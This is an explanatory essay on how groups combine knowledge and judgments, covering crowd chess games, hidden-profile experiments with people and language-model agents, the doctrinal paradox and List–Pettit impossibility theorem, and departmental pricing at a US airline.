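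Carlsen, however, rated the pawn advance more highly than the coaches did. He was pleased when he first saw it, then realised that he had overlooked a reply three moves later that made the position equal. He said the crowd did not give him "a single chance" after the opening. The game reached an ending with queens, where Black could force a draw by repeating the position. The crowd took the draw after a final disagreement in the chat, described in Rediff's *Carlsen held to a draw by more than 1.4 lakh players* (2025), over whether to keep playing and risk defeat.

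### How strong the crowds were

An average member of Chess.com playing Carlsen alone would almost certainly lose, so the 2025 crowd clearly showed weak synergy. The 1999 crowd probably did too, since it still had a drawn position against Kasparov after 53 moves. Judging how far above their average members these crowds played is much harder.

One draw doesn't settle how the public's strength compares with Carlsen's. Under chess's Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points below an opponent should average about 0.09 points a game, with a draw counting as half a point. If that player never won, they would still draw about two games in eleven. Carlsen also won two Freestyle chess tournaments during the early part of the game, and Mattson wondered whether he was tired.

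Chess.com once made a much more confident estimate of a crowd's strength. While Anand was world champion, he played 20 games at once and drew the one against more than 5,000 Chess.com members. In *World Champ Draws Match vs World!*, Rensch suggested, based on earlier vote games, that such a crowd played at a rating of 2650 or more, the level of a strong grandmaster. But Anand was dividing his attention between 20 boards, and when he later played a much larger crowd as his only opponent, he won in 24 moves.

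More recent games make the estimate look too generous. In autumn 2025 Levy Rozman, a popular chess streamer and international master (one rank below grandmaster), checkmated a crowd of 225,054. TarjeiJS reports in *GothamChess Checkmates 225,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess Game* that Mattson was coaching again and that the crowd once more pushed a pawn to c5 against advice. This time the move was a mistake. On the next move the coaches won support for a creative recovery by 17 votes, but three moves later the crowd fell into a trap.

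In 2026 Judit Polgár, the strongest woman in chess history, checkmated another crowd, this one of 77,000 people, in 27 moves. She told TarjeiJS, in *Judit Polgar Crushes The World, Checkmates 77,000 Players In 27 Moves*, that the crowd was hard to rate because players rated from 400 to 2100 might have made its one mistake in the opening. The largest crowd lost to the opponent with the lowest title, so adding voters does not reliably make a crowd stronger.

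Coaching probably helped, but these games cannot show how much, because every crowd had coaches and no one replayed a game without them. The coaches' influence also varied. The 1999 crowd followed one coach for 41 moves, while the 2025 crowd overruled its coaches on move 12 without hurting its game.

How well a crowd plays may also depend on how long it has to talk. A day is long enough for one person to spot a blunder and warn thousands of others. In a 2024 game against the American grandmaster Hans Niemann, the crowd had only 30 seconds a move and chose among three moves suggested by an AI. World Chess' *Historic Chess Record at Web Summit 2024* (2024) reports that more than 106,000 people took part and picked grandmaster-level moves almost half the time. *Hans Niemann vs You* (2024), the event's own page, records that they lost. The loss is weak evidence that crowds need time to talk,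 because Niemann's game differed from Carlsen's in many other ways.

Carlsen's record is just as mixed. TarjeiJS recounts in *Magnus Vs. The World Hits 100,000 Participants, Breaks All-Time Record* that Carlsen had played the Norwegian public twice before. He drew in 2002, when he was 11, and won a game on prime-time television in 2014, when he was world champion.

These games don't show whether a crowd played better than its best member. Khalifman, who helped the 1999 crowd, won the world title of FIDE, the international chess federation, while the game was going on. Playing alone with the same time and computer help, he might have drawn with Kasparov or lost sooner. The 2025 crowd had the grandmaster Benjamin Bok as a coach, and he had recently finished ahead of Carlsen in an online tournament, according to Chess.com's *Announcing Your Coaches For Magnus Carlsen Vs. The World*. A series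 of games between Carlsen and Bok at one move a day would have provided a comparison for the crowd's draw.

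## Groups that hold the facts and miss the answer

Everyone in the chess crowds could see the whole board, but in most organisations people know different things, which is one of the main reasons for holding meetings. Psychologists use a decision task called a *hidden profile* to test how well groups combine such knowledge. The best option becomes clear only when the members pool facts that they hold separately.

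Suppose three people must choose between options A and B, and every merit counts equally. B has four merits, and all three people know all of them. A has six, but each person knows only two, and no two people know the same ones. Each person therefore knows of four merits for B and two for A, and prefers B, although together they know of six for A. All three vote for B, and weighting their votes would not help because nobody has voted for A.

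### The student president experiment

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), American university students chose among three imaginary candidates for student body president. Each candidate's profile had 16 items, such as hobbies, grades and opinions on dormitory rules. Other students had already rated eight of candidate A's items good and four bad. They had rated four items good and four bad for each of B and C. The rest were neutral.

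The students read about the candidates, privately recorded a favourite, handed back the descriptions and met in groups of four to agree on a choice. In some groups, everyone had read the full profiles. In the others, each member had read only part of them, though the four together had read every item. Each of these members saw all of candidate A's bad points but only two of his good ones.

Stasser and Titus split the information in two ways. In one version, every member's description favoured B. In the other, two members' descriptions favoured B and two favoured C, because they hoped disagreement would bring out more facts. They warned all the students that other members might have information they lacked.

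| What members had read | Members for A before discussion | Members for A after discussion | Groups choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full profiles | 67% | 85% | 83% |
| Partial profiles, all favouring B | 25% | 20% | 24% |
| Partial profiles, half favouring B and half C | 21% | 17% | 12% |

The disagreement did not help, and with about 20 groups in each row, the difference between 24% and 12% could easily be chance. Groups mostly chose whichever candidate had the most support at the start. When three of the four members began with the same favourite, 24 of 25 groups chose that candidate. Only seven groups with partial profiles chose A, and each happened to include at least two members who already preferred him.

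### Failing to exceed the members

The groups with partial profiles chose badly, but mostly no worse than their members would have chosen alone. When the profiles all favoured B, 25% of members and 24% of groups picked A, the right choice. When the profiles conflicted, two of the 17 groups picked A, compared with the three or four expected from the members' own rate.

In the three-person example, every baseline used so far is zero, even ideal pooling, because nobody working alone chooses A. The group also scores zero, so it does no better or worse than its members. Its process loss shows only when it is compared with a person or group that has all the facts.

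Real groups are less clear-cut because a few members usually prefer the best option anyway. If a quarter of people prefer A, about 68% of randomly formed groups of four will include at least one of them, so Stasser and Titus's groups fell short of the ideal-pooling baseline. But A's supporters had read the same slanted descriptions as everyone else, and the other members had no particular reason to follow them.

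Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, in *Process gains in group decision making*, found that groups facing hidden profiles did better than their members' average before discussion, which is called weak synergy, but worse than they would have done without faulty group processes. Groups can therefore show weak synergy and still fail to use much of what their members know.

### Why the decisive facts stay out of the discussion

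Shared facts are more likely to come up even if nobody is biased. Suppose each of the three people choosing between A and B has a 30% chance of mentioning each fact they know. All three know each merit of B, so the chance that at least one of them mentions it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Only one person knows each merit of A, so its chance is 30%. On average, the discussion covers 2.6 merits of B and 1.8 of A.

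A member who simply counts merits will switch to A only after hearing at least three of the four merits of A that the others know. That happens about 8% of the time. If everyone had an 80% chance of mentioning each fact they knew, it would happen 82% of the time.

People also tend to argue for the option they already prefer. Stasser and Titus suggest that they remember the facts in its favour more easily, and that others expect them to defend their choice. In their experiment, members with partial profiles remembered more of the winner's good points after the discussion than before, and they had already read most of those points beforehand. They could have learned the winner's bad points from each other, but their recall of those did not improve significantly.

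A group may still miss the answer after sharing every fact, because people judge new facts by whether they fit their first preference. In *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*, Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021) cite a calculation that this bias alone would make almost half of groups fail, even if they exchanged all their information.

Repetition makes the case for the wrong option seem stronger. A fact that three people know may come up three times, and each mention can make it seem better supported, although it is still one fact. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* attributes part of the problem to people's failure to correct for this. Mentioning shared facts also brings a social reward. In experiments by Wittenbaum, Hubbell and Zuckerman, reported in *Mutual Enhancement*, people rated each other more favourably when they mentioned information they both had.

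Groups can fail this way even when their members' interests don't conflict, though conflicting interests could also keep people from sharing what they know. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* describes an experiment in which researchers gave all the members the same preferences and paid them for good choices. The groups still chose the inferior option most of the time.

### What 65 studies found

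In a meta-analysis of 65 studies of hidden profiles, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod (2012) found that groups discussed much more shared than unshared information. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information, according to the summary of their results in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*.

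Nicholson and colleagues also found in the meta-analysis that groups made better decisions when they brought up more of their unshared facts, with a correlation of 0.56. The share of discussion spent on such facts mattered less, with a correlation of 0.25. A group can spend half an hour on one unshared fact and never mention five others. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had similarly found that three-person groups talked more about what they all knew, but that only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

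*Zoom and its Discontents*, a paper about decisions in children's heart medicine, notes that, in the meta-analysis, groups communicating by computer shared as much unique information as face-to-face groups and decided equally well. It also cites a study in which clinical teams made more wrong diagnoses when the case contained a hidden profile.

These experiments do not show how often hidden profiles occur at work. Researchers design the tasks so that the shared facts favour the wrong option, but in many real decisions those facts favour the right one, and a group can choose well without pooling much. The preference for shared facts seems to extend beyond the laboratory. In *Information Sharing and Cognitive Centrality*, by Abele, Stasser and Vaughan-Parsons, senior business executives gathered their own information about job candidates and also mentioned shared facts more than unique ones,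 though apparently for different reasons.

### What helps groups pool their facts

One simple remedy is to exchange facts before anyone announces a preference. Nicholson and colleagues describe an experiment in which 40% of groups that did this solved a hidden profile, compared with 7% of groups that announced their preferences first. In a related experiment, people worked alone. Of those who read the supposed preferences of fellow group members, 28% found the best option, compared with 61% of those who read no preferences, even though one of the invented members sometimes favoured that option.

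Groups also decide better when they know who is informed about what, or when they have to rank all the options instead of choosing one. Making a group answerable to an outside audience, however, improved neither its discussion nor its decisions. Nicholson and colleagues asked groups working on a hiring task to imagine that their decision had turned out badly and explain why. The groups then shared more information and made better decisions.

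Disagreement helps less reliably. Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues found in *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups* that three-person groups choosing a professor considered more unshared information when one member really preferred a different candidate. In another experiment, assigning each member a candidate to defend brought out more facts but did not improve decisions. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions but had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out.

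### HiddenBench

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks for groups of language models. In one task, four village leaders must choose whether to evacuate people across a bridge, through a tunnel or up a hill. They all know that a mudslide has blocked the hill's walking trails. One leader knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, leaving the hill, which people can still reach by car.

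Li and colleagues wrote three of the tasks, adapted five from psychology experiments and had the model GPT-4.1 generate 200 more. They kept 57 of these, which GPT-4.1 usually solved with all the facts but rarely with one agent's share. They then tested 15 models in groups, usually of four. Groups with the facts split among their members reached 30.1% accuracy after discussion, while single agents with all the facts reached 80.7%.

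Discussion usually helped. Before it, the agents were right only 8% to 22% of the time, depending on the model. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 67% of the time after group discussion, but 98% of the time when it worked alone with all the facts. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

On three of the tasks, Li and colleagues also tested 96 people in groups of four. GPT-4.1 reasoned better than the people when it had all the facts, but did worse in groups.

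| Three tasks | Split facts, before discussion | Split facts, after discussion | All facts, no discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

The models failed mainly because they didn't get the facts into the discussion. On 18 tasks, groups of GPT-4.1 agents were right 3.7% of the time. When the researchers automatically added everything each agent knew to its first message, accuracy rose to 92.6%. Telling agents to share all their information worked less well, raising accuracy on three tasks from 23.3% to 46.7%. The standard instructions told agents to keep each message to one or two sentences, which may have discouraged them from listing facts.

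A short procedure recovered most of the loss. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. It then summarised the evidence and voted. This raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on the 18 tasks from 3.7% to 80%. Telling agents to disagree was as unreliable as telling people to. On the three tasks, having one agent in four argue against the others roughly doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%.

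Larger groups gained less from discussion. Accuracy rose by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. The task design probably explains part of this difference, since the instructions for generating tasks required every private fact to be necessary. Sharing is therefore a conjunctive task, in which the group can fail because one member stays silent. If each agent has an 80% chance of revealing its fact, a group of three shares all its facts 51% of the time and a group of seven does so 21% of the time.

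### Newer experiments on dissent and facts

In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied groups in which some agents had enough evidence to find the answer alone. If such a group settles on a wrong answer, it does worse than its best member. They asked each agent for its answer both privately and in the discussion, and counted an agent as withholding dissent if it privately disagreed with the majority but publicly gave the majority's answer.

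In one mathematical model, agents withhold dissent with probability c. An agent that withholds dissent also privately adopts the majority's answer with probability a. Open disagreement makes agents reconsider, and γ measures how much more often this corrects an error than creates one. A small minority with the right answer grows if (1 − c)γ > ca, or equivalently if c < γ/(γ + a). If γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, for example, the minority can win over the group only if agents withhold dissent less than about 55% of the time.

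In tests on nine models, discussion helped less as withholding rose above this threshold, as predicted. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced withholding, and telling them to value cohesion increased it. Models that reason before answering often stated their disagreement, but they also tended to adopt the majority's view and to share only evidence for their own answer. Switching off their reasoning made discussion more useful.

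But a group cannot solve a pure hidden profile just by sharing honest opinions. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which one agent knows which of two equally likely connectors a customer ordered and another knows which one arrived. Each agent correctly puts the chance of a match at 50%, so combining their estimates doesn't help determine whether the connectors match. On 60 more complicated cases of this kind, combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers, while sharing the facts gave 60.

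Passing on every fact is easy when each agent has only one, but harder in an organisation where people hold thousands. At General Motors, what some employees knew about a faulty ignition switch did not reach others who needed it. Chu and Shen tested a small version of this problem, in which one agent had an error code and another had the manual. With a tight limit on message length, the agents got 74 of 100 cases right when the agent with the manual didn't know the code and sent as many entries as would fit. They got all 100 right when the other agent first told it the code.

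## Panels whose majority verdicts contradict each other

Even a group whose members share every fact and reason without mistakes can contradict itself. Suppose three judges hear a claim for breach of contract, and the law makes the defendant liable only if a valid contract existed and the defendant broke it. Kornhauser and Sager (2004), in *The Many as One*, give the example of a court that splits like this:

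| | Valid contract? | Contract broken? | Defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge Y | No | Yes | No |
| Judge Z | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not. Two of the three judges accept that there was a contract, two accept that the defendant broke it, and two reject the conclusion that the defendant is liable. The defendant therefore wins if the court votes on the outcome, but loses if it votes on each issue and then applies the law. Legal scholars call this the *doctrinal paradox*, and philosophers call the general problem the *discursive dilemma*. The court may still reach the right verdict, but the majority's answers are less coherent than any single judge's.

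In an example from *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002), three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to buy it only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can bear the loss of pay. Each worker doubts a different condition, so all three vote against the device, even though each condition has majority support.

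Such splits need not be rare. If three judges each accept each of two premises 70% of the time, independently, the pattern in the table appears in about 13% of cases. Adding members can make it more common. In a very large group whose members each accept each premise 60% of the time, again independently, about 60% accept each premise but only about 36% accept both, so a contradiction is almost certain. In practice, people who accept one premise are often more likely to accept the other, which makes contradictions less frequent.

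### Arizona v. Fulminante

In 1991 a death sentence depended on how the US Supreme Court counted its votes. Arizona police suspected Oreste Fulminante of murdering his 11-year-old stepdaughter in 1982, but did not charge him. He later went to a federal prison in New York for a firearms offence and befriended Anthony Sarivola, an inmate who was posing as a gangster while working as a paid FBI informant. Sarivola said he knew other prisoners were treating Fulminante roughly because of a rumour that he had killed a child, and offered to protect him if he told the truth. Fulminante then confessed.

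Sarivola's wife testified that Fulminante had also confessed to her after his release. An Arizona jury heard about both confessions and convicted him of murder, and he received a death sentence. The state's supreme court ruled that Sarivola had coerced the first confession, and ordered a new trial without it. Arizona then appealed.

In *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), the nine justices of the US Supreme Court had to decide whether the defendant's confession was coerced, and whether a court may ever excuse the use of a coerced confession as a *harmless error*, meaning one that did not contribute to the conviction. If so, they also had to decide whether the error in this case was harmless. The last column below shows the result that follows from each justice's own views.

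| Justices | Coerced? | Can such an error be harmless? | Harmless here? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, Marshall, Blackmun, Stevens | Yes | No | No | New trial |
| Scalia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Conviction stands |
| Kennedy | No | Yes | No | Conviction stands |
| Rehnquist, O'Connor | No | Yes | Yes | Conviction stands |
| Souter | No | Yes | No opinion given | Conviction stands |
| Majority | Yes, 5–4 | Yes, 5–4 | No, 5–3 | Conviction stands, 5–4 |

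Fulminante won a new trial because the justices' votes were counted issue by issue, and majorities found that his confession was coerced and that using it was not harmless. If the votes had been counted by outcome, his conviction would have been upheld, because five justices each had some reason to let it stand.

Anthony Kennedy broke the deadlock by voting against the result of his own reasoning. He thought the confession was voluntary and the trial judge had therefore made no error, but he accepted the majority's finding of coercion "in the interests of providing a clear mandate" to the Arizona court. He also thought the confession had probably influenced the jury too much to be harmless, so he voted for a new trial. White's group deferred to a majority too. They believed such an error could never be harmless, but answered the third question because five colleagues disagreed.

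The Court normally counts votes by outcome, and its justices rarely do what Kennedy did. In *McDonald v. City of Chicago* (2010), five justices held that the constitutional right to own a handgun applies against states and cities as well as the federal government. The lawyers had offered two clauses of the Constitution as grounds. Cohen (2011) points out in *The Paradox of McDonald v. City of Chicago* that five justices rejected one clause and eight rejected the other, so gun owners would have lost if the Court had counted votes by issue. He counts at least two dozen such contradictions in the Court's history.

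The justices have no settled policy for these cases. In *McDonald*, Clarence Thomas kept to the unusual reasoning that created the contradiction, but in *Borden v. United States* (2021) he switched his vote to avoid a contradiction of the same form. *A Tale of Two Vote Switches* argues that he didn't need to switch, since lower courts had mostly applied *McDonald* without difficulty. In *The One and the Many* (1993), Kornhauser and Sager proposed that judges openly discuss which way of counting votes suits a case and then hold a "metavote" on it. Nash objects in *A context-sensitive voting protocol paradigm for multimember courts* that judges may disagree about that too.

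### List and Pettit's impossibility theorem

Christian List and Philip Pettit asked whether any aggregation rule could avoid these contradictions. They considered a group of at least two people who judge two basic propositions, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and its negation. They assumed that every member accepts either the proposition or its negation in each case (completeness), never accepts both (consistency), and accepts whatever follows from their other judgments (deductive closure).

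The group's judgments should have the same three properties, and List and Pettit add three conditions on the rule that produces them:

- *Universal domain*: the rule works for every combination of judgments that such members could hold.
- *Anonymity*: the result stays the same if members swap judgments with one another.
- *Systematicity*: the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on which members accept it, and in the same way for every proposition.

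List and Pettit proved that no rule can meet all these requirements.

The contract case shows why. Let P be "there was a valid contract" and Q be "the defendant broke it". Under anonymity and systematicity, the verdict on a proposition depends only on how many judges accept it, so propositions with equal support must receive the same verdict. Two judges accept P, two accept Q, and two accept that P and Q are not both true. The court must therefore accept all three propositions or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it has rejected the negation of "P and Q", so completeness requires it to accept "P and Q". This is also inconsistent, because "P and Q" implies P, which the court has rejected.

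The same argument covers larger courts with an odd number of judges. Judges can be added in pairs, with one who accepts both P and Q and one who rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter and one opponent to each of the three propositions, so the majorities don't change. In a group with an even number of members, half can accept "P and Q" while the other half accept its negation. The group must then accept both statements, which is inconsistent, or neither, which is incomplete.

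The proof does not assume majority voting, so requiring a two-thirds or unanimous vote doesn't avoid the problem. But the theorem shows only that each voting rule it covers fails for some combination of views, which may rarely occur.

### Condorcet's cycle and Arrow's theorem

Condorcet had found a similar problem with preferences in the eighteenth century. Josh Cohen's lecture notes *Social Choice* introduce it with a class that must choose whether to meet at 9, 10 or 11. Suppose a third of the students rank the times 9, 10, 11, another third rank them 10, 11, 9, and the rest rank them 11, 9, 10. Two-thirds then prefer 9 to 10, two-thirds prefer 10 to 11, and two-thirds prefer 11 to 9. Each student's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so whichever time the class picks, two-thirds would rather meet at another.

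Around 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no rule for combining individual rankings can meet four conditions and always produce a complete group ranking without cycles. *Social choice* (Sen, 2008) lists the conditions. The rule must handle every combination of individual rankings. If everyone prefers one option to another, so must the group. The group's ranking of two options may depend only on how members rank those two. No member may be a dictator, whose preferences always prevail.

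Arrow's theorem is about ranking options, while List and Pettit's is about accepting or rejecting connected statements. The problems overlap because the students' cycle amounts to three majority judgments that cannot all be true: 9 is better than 10, 10 is better than 11, and 11 is better than 9. But List and Pettit argue in a companion paper, *Aggregating sets of judgments: two impossibility results compared*, that neither theorem is a trivial consequence of the other.

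### Ways out and what they cost

A group can stay consistent by voting only on the premises and deducing the conclusion from them. This gives up systematicity, because the group no longer votes on every proposition. It may also overrule the members on the question they care about most. The three workers, for example, would lose their pay rise although all of them opposed giving it up.

Members may also disagree about what counts as a premise. Kornhauser and Sager imagine a community in which one third wants to ease restrictions on abortion for the sake of equality, another third wants to ease them for the sake of autonomy, and the rest don't want to ease them. A majority rejects each argument, but two-thirds support the change, and these supporters may be more confident in the change than in their reasons for it.

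Voting on premises also doesn't record how confident people are. Someone who is 60% sure of each of two independent premises may vote yes on both, but should put the chance that both are true at only 36%. That person may then vote no on whether both are true, so one person's yes-or-no answers can conflict as badly as a committee's.

Neither way of counting is always more accurate. Suppose three judges each have an independent 70% chance of being right about each issue. The table shows how often they reach the correct verdict on liability.

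| What really happened | One judge alone | Court voting by issue | Court voting by outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid contract, broken | 49.0% | 61.5% | 48.5% |
| Only one of the two conditions holds | 79.0% | 83.1% | 88.6% |
| Neither condition holds | 91.0% | 95.3% | 97.7% |

A court that votes issue by issue is more likely than one that votes on the outcome to find a liable defendant liable, but less likely to clear a defendant who is not. Kornhauser and Sager report that Wlodek Rabinowicz proved a more general version of this result. When the defendant is liable, a court that votes on the outcome is slightly less likely to reach the right verdict than its average member.

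Another solution is to drop anonymity and give one person the last word. The group is then as consistent as that person, but it makes all of that person's mistakes and can ignore everyone else's knowledge. List and Pettit observe that company directors have roughly this role, although shareholders can revolt. A milder version lets a chair decide only when the majority verdicts contradict each other.

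A group that makes its decisions one at a time can revise earlier ones. List and Pettit's example is a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it must decide whether to cut other spending. If it refuses to borrow, it must either overrule a majority that opposes the cuts or break one of its earlier promises, which may upset people who relied on that promise. If a group never revises its decisions, the order of the votes decides the result. A court that first ruled that the contract was valid and the defendant not liable would have to conclude that the defendant had kept the contract, although two of its three judges believe the defendant broke it.

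Groups can also require more than a bare majority. If three propositions are connected, accepting only those with more than two-thirds support prevents contradictions. But every majority in the contract case is exactly two-thirds, so the court would decide nothing under this rule.

Sometimes the majority's verdicts don't contradict each other. Suppose an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, for each proposition, all its supporters are on one side and all its opponents are on the other. The majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, so its verdicts are consistent if that person's views are. Discussion may bring members closer to such an arrangement, but it isn't guaranteed to.

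### Groups with views of their own

Pettit concludes from the dilemma that a group pursuing a purpose must keep its judgments consistent as a whole, even when this means overruling a majority. The group has to act on those judgments and defend them to members and outsiders, which it cannot do if they contradict each other. Such a group can hold views that its members do not share, as the workers' company would if it voted on premises.

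In *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), Pettit calls these groups *social integrates* and argues that they are intentional subjects and even persons. A 2001 draft of the paper describes their way of thinking as "starkly discontinuous" with that of their members. He still holds that a group's views come from what its members think and do, without a collective spirit absorbing anyone's mind. But nobody can work out those views by asking what most members believe. Pettit (2023) also counts states as group agents.

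How far a group's views can differ from its members' views depends on how the group keeps its verdicts consistent. If it lets its chair decide, its views are the chair's. If its members can be ordered on a single spectrum of opinion, the majority's views are those of the member in the middle. Voting on premises can produce a view that no member holds, but the members can still abandon the procedure. Three workers who all opposed a pay cut probably would if the procedure endorsed one.

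Kornhauser and Sager also deny that every group needs consistent reasons. In one of their examples, three friends choose between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Two think food quality should decide, and two think the rib restaurant has better food. But two want to go to the bistro, one because it is round the corner. The friends should just go to the bistro. Consistency matters more to a court, whose reasons guide later cases.

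### Firms and agencies

Most organisations settle few questions by vote, but the philosopher Daniel Little thinks they have a similar problem. He argues in *Deficiencies of practical rationality in organizations* that they lack a person's unity of belief and intention. In an international crisis, for example, a government combines assessments from intelligence, military and trade specialists, who see the situation differently and use different methods. An organisation may also pursue two policies that undermine each other because different offices chose them, and its goals can change quickly as outside interests gain or lose influence.

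Little's *Mistakes by organizations* applies this idea to the Ford Pinto, a car with a dangerous design. According to Little, Ford's top executives never intended to sell an unsafe car, but the company's units were only loosely connected, and decisions that seemed reasonable to each unit together produced one. His account is brief and does not trace each decision, so it illustrates the idea without establishing that this is what happened at Ford.

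Little compares his view to Arrow's theorem and suggests that no organisational design can guarantee a high degree of consistency. The analogy is weakest for hierarchies. Arrow's theorem assumes that there is no dictator, and List and Pettit's assumes that the rule treats all members alike. A company whose chief executive decides everything meets neither condition, so neither theorem rules out its being perfectly consistent.

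But no chief executive can decide everything in a large company, and delegation can produce contradictions without any votes. A company might give the three questions in the contract case to different managers who hold the same opinions as the judges. The manager who agrees with Judge Z would rule that the contract is valid, the one who agrees with Judge Y would rule that the other side broke it, and either of them would say there is no liability. The company would then hold the same contradictory views as the court, although each manager's own views are consistent.

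*Limits on Power and Rationality* (2020) shows formally that a rule assigning each choice to a particular person can satisfy Arrow's other conditions, but only under a weaker standard of consistency than his.

The theorems apply most directly to the parts of organisations that vote, such as boards and promotion committees. Elsewhere, a manager with authority over both departments can remove a contradiction by overruling one of them, if she notices it and wants to. She might not because of poor communication, conflicting priorities or one of Little's other explanations for organisational failure. But the theorems hold even for members who are honest, fully informed and committed to the same goal.

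Little may also overestimate how consistent individuals are. He acknowledges that people deceive themselves and fail to carry out their plans, but still treats a person as reasonably consistent over time. Kornhauser and Sager are more careful because they compare groups with an "idealized individual" who has resolved all her conflicting views. A real company may fall far short of that ideal and still be more consistent than many of its employees.

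## How an airline and retail chains fall short of their own profit goal

Economists usually model a company as a *unitary actor*, a single mind with one goal, normally profit. They can calculate the most profitable decision and predict that the company will make it. The prediction can fail even when everyone in the company wants profit, if departments act on contradictory views like those of the managers who gave different answers about the contract. Economists have measured this failure in the ticket prices of a large US airline and, less directly, in the shelf prices of American supermarkets.

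Researchers have long doubted that an organisation acts as a single rational decision-maker. Herbert Simon argued in 1955 that people and organisations lack the information and computing power to find the best option, so they settle for workable methods, an idea that became known as *bounded rationality*. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described companies as coalitions whose departments have their own goals and sometimes manipulate the information they pass on. *Organizational Structure and Pricing* (Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues, 2024) found both shortcuts and manipulated information at the airline, but no sign that its departments had conflicting goals.

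### How the airline sets a fare

The airline, which remains anonymous, gave Hortaçsu and colleagues its bookings, fares, forecasts and website searches, along with the code of its pricing program. Their draft, revised in January 2023, describes data on nearly 300,000 flights and 470 domestic routes over two years. The researchers could see what each department had decided and rerun the program with different decisions.

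Three departments contribute to every price. Network planning chooses the routes, timetables and aircraft, which fixes the number of seats. The pricing department draws up a list of fares for each route, with conditions such as buying 14 days ahead. Revenue management forecasts how many people will buy at each price. A program then uses the number of seats, the list of fares and the forecast to work out how many seats to offer at each fare. About nine in ten passengers buy the cheapest fare on offer, so in practice a flight's price is the lowest fare that still has seats.

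Job advertisements show that all major US airlines divide the work in this way, as do many hotel, cruise and car rental companies.

The program descends from a rule that Ken Littlewood devised at the British airline BOAC in 1972. An airline that sells a cheap seat today may have to turn away someone who would have paid more next week. Suppose there are two fares, a low one p_L for people who book early and a high one p_H for people who book late. If D is the number of late customers, the airline should hold back an s-th seat for them as long as

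p_H × P(D ≥ s) > p_L.

Suppose the fares are $100 and $250, and the airline expects ten late customers, who arrive at random (following a Poisson distribution). The chance that at least 11 turn up is 41.7%, so holding back an eleventh seat brings in about $104 on average. Holding back a twelfth brings in only $76, so the airline should hold back 11 seats and sell the rest at $100.

A higher forecast makes the rule hold back more seats. If the airline expects 12 late customers instead of 10, it holds back 13 seats, and the cheap fare sells out sooner. Anyone who controls the forecast can therefore raise the prices customers pay without changing the fares.

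For longer menus, the airline uses a program based on a 1987 method called EMSR-b, which compares each fare with an average of all the higher ones. This is a *heuristic*, a quick method that doesn't guarantee the best answer. Finding the best answer would be hopeless, because even the smallest flights in the data have more than 10^1000 possible combinations of fares and numbers of seats at each fare. The program's code has hardly changed in 25 years.

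### What the program leaves out

The program prices each flight separately, although a cheap fare on an airline's 9 a.m. flight draws passengers away from its 11 a.m. flight. Each booking also leaves fewer seats for everyone travelling that day, so a booking on one flight should raise the price of both. Hortaçsu and colleagues looked at days when only one of two flights received bookings. The program raised its estimate of what a remaining seat was worth on that flight, but left the other flight's estimate and price unchanged.

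The program doesn't take rivals' prices into account. The pricing department can respond to a rival's $50 fare by adding a $50 fare to the menu, but the program may allocate no seats to that fare if the forecast suggests they will sell for more later. Customers then can't buy the fare the department approved.

The program also treats future demand as if it all arrived at once, even though it recalculates the seats every day until departure. This tends to make it undervalue seats and price them too low.

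Some faults come from how the departments' systems connect. In 11.7% of observations, the program reserved seats for fares that no longer existed, because revenue management was using an out-of-date menu. The menus also have large gaps between fares. Even when the estimated value of a seat changed by more than $100, the price changed only about a fifth of the time.

### Low fares and inflated forecasts

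The airline's own forecasts implied that its cheapest fares were too low. The *price elasticity of demand* is roughly the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity is −0.5, raising a fare from $100 to $110 loses about five of every 100 passengers, and revenue from them rises from $10,000 to $10,450. Economists call demand *inelastic* when the elasticity is between 0 and −1. An airline facing inelastic demand can earn more by charging more and carrying fewer people, even if nobody else buys the empty seats.

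According to revenue management's models, demand at the lowest fare on the menu was inelastic in 98% of the sample. An ideal pricing program would never offer such a fare, but the airline's program offers the lowest fare whenever it forecasts plenty of empty seats. The pricing department sets the fare menus without using the demand models.

Revenue management knows about the problem but has no authority to remove fares, so its analysts inflate their forecasts to make the program hold back more seats and raise prices. Their forecasts exceeded actual sales by 15% on average, and by nearly 25% about three months before departure. Inflating the forecasts helped a good deal, since demand was inelastic at 38% of the prices customers saw, compared with the 98% expected if the program had always offered the lowest fare.

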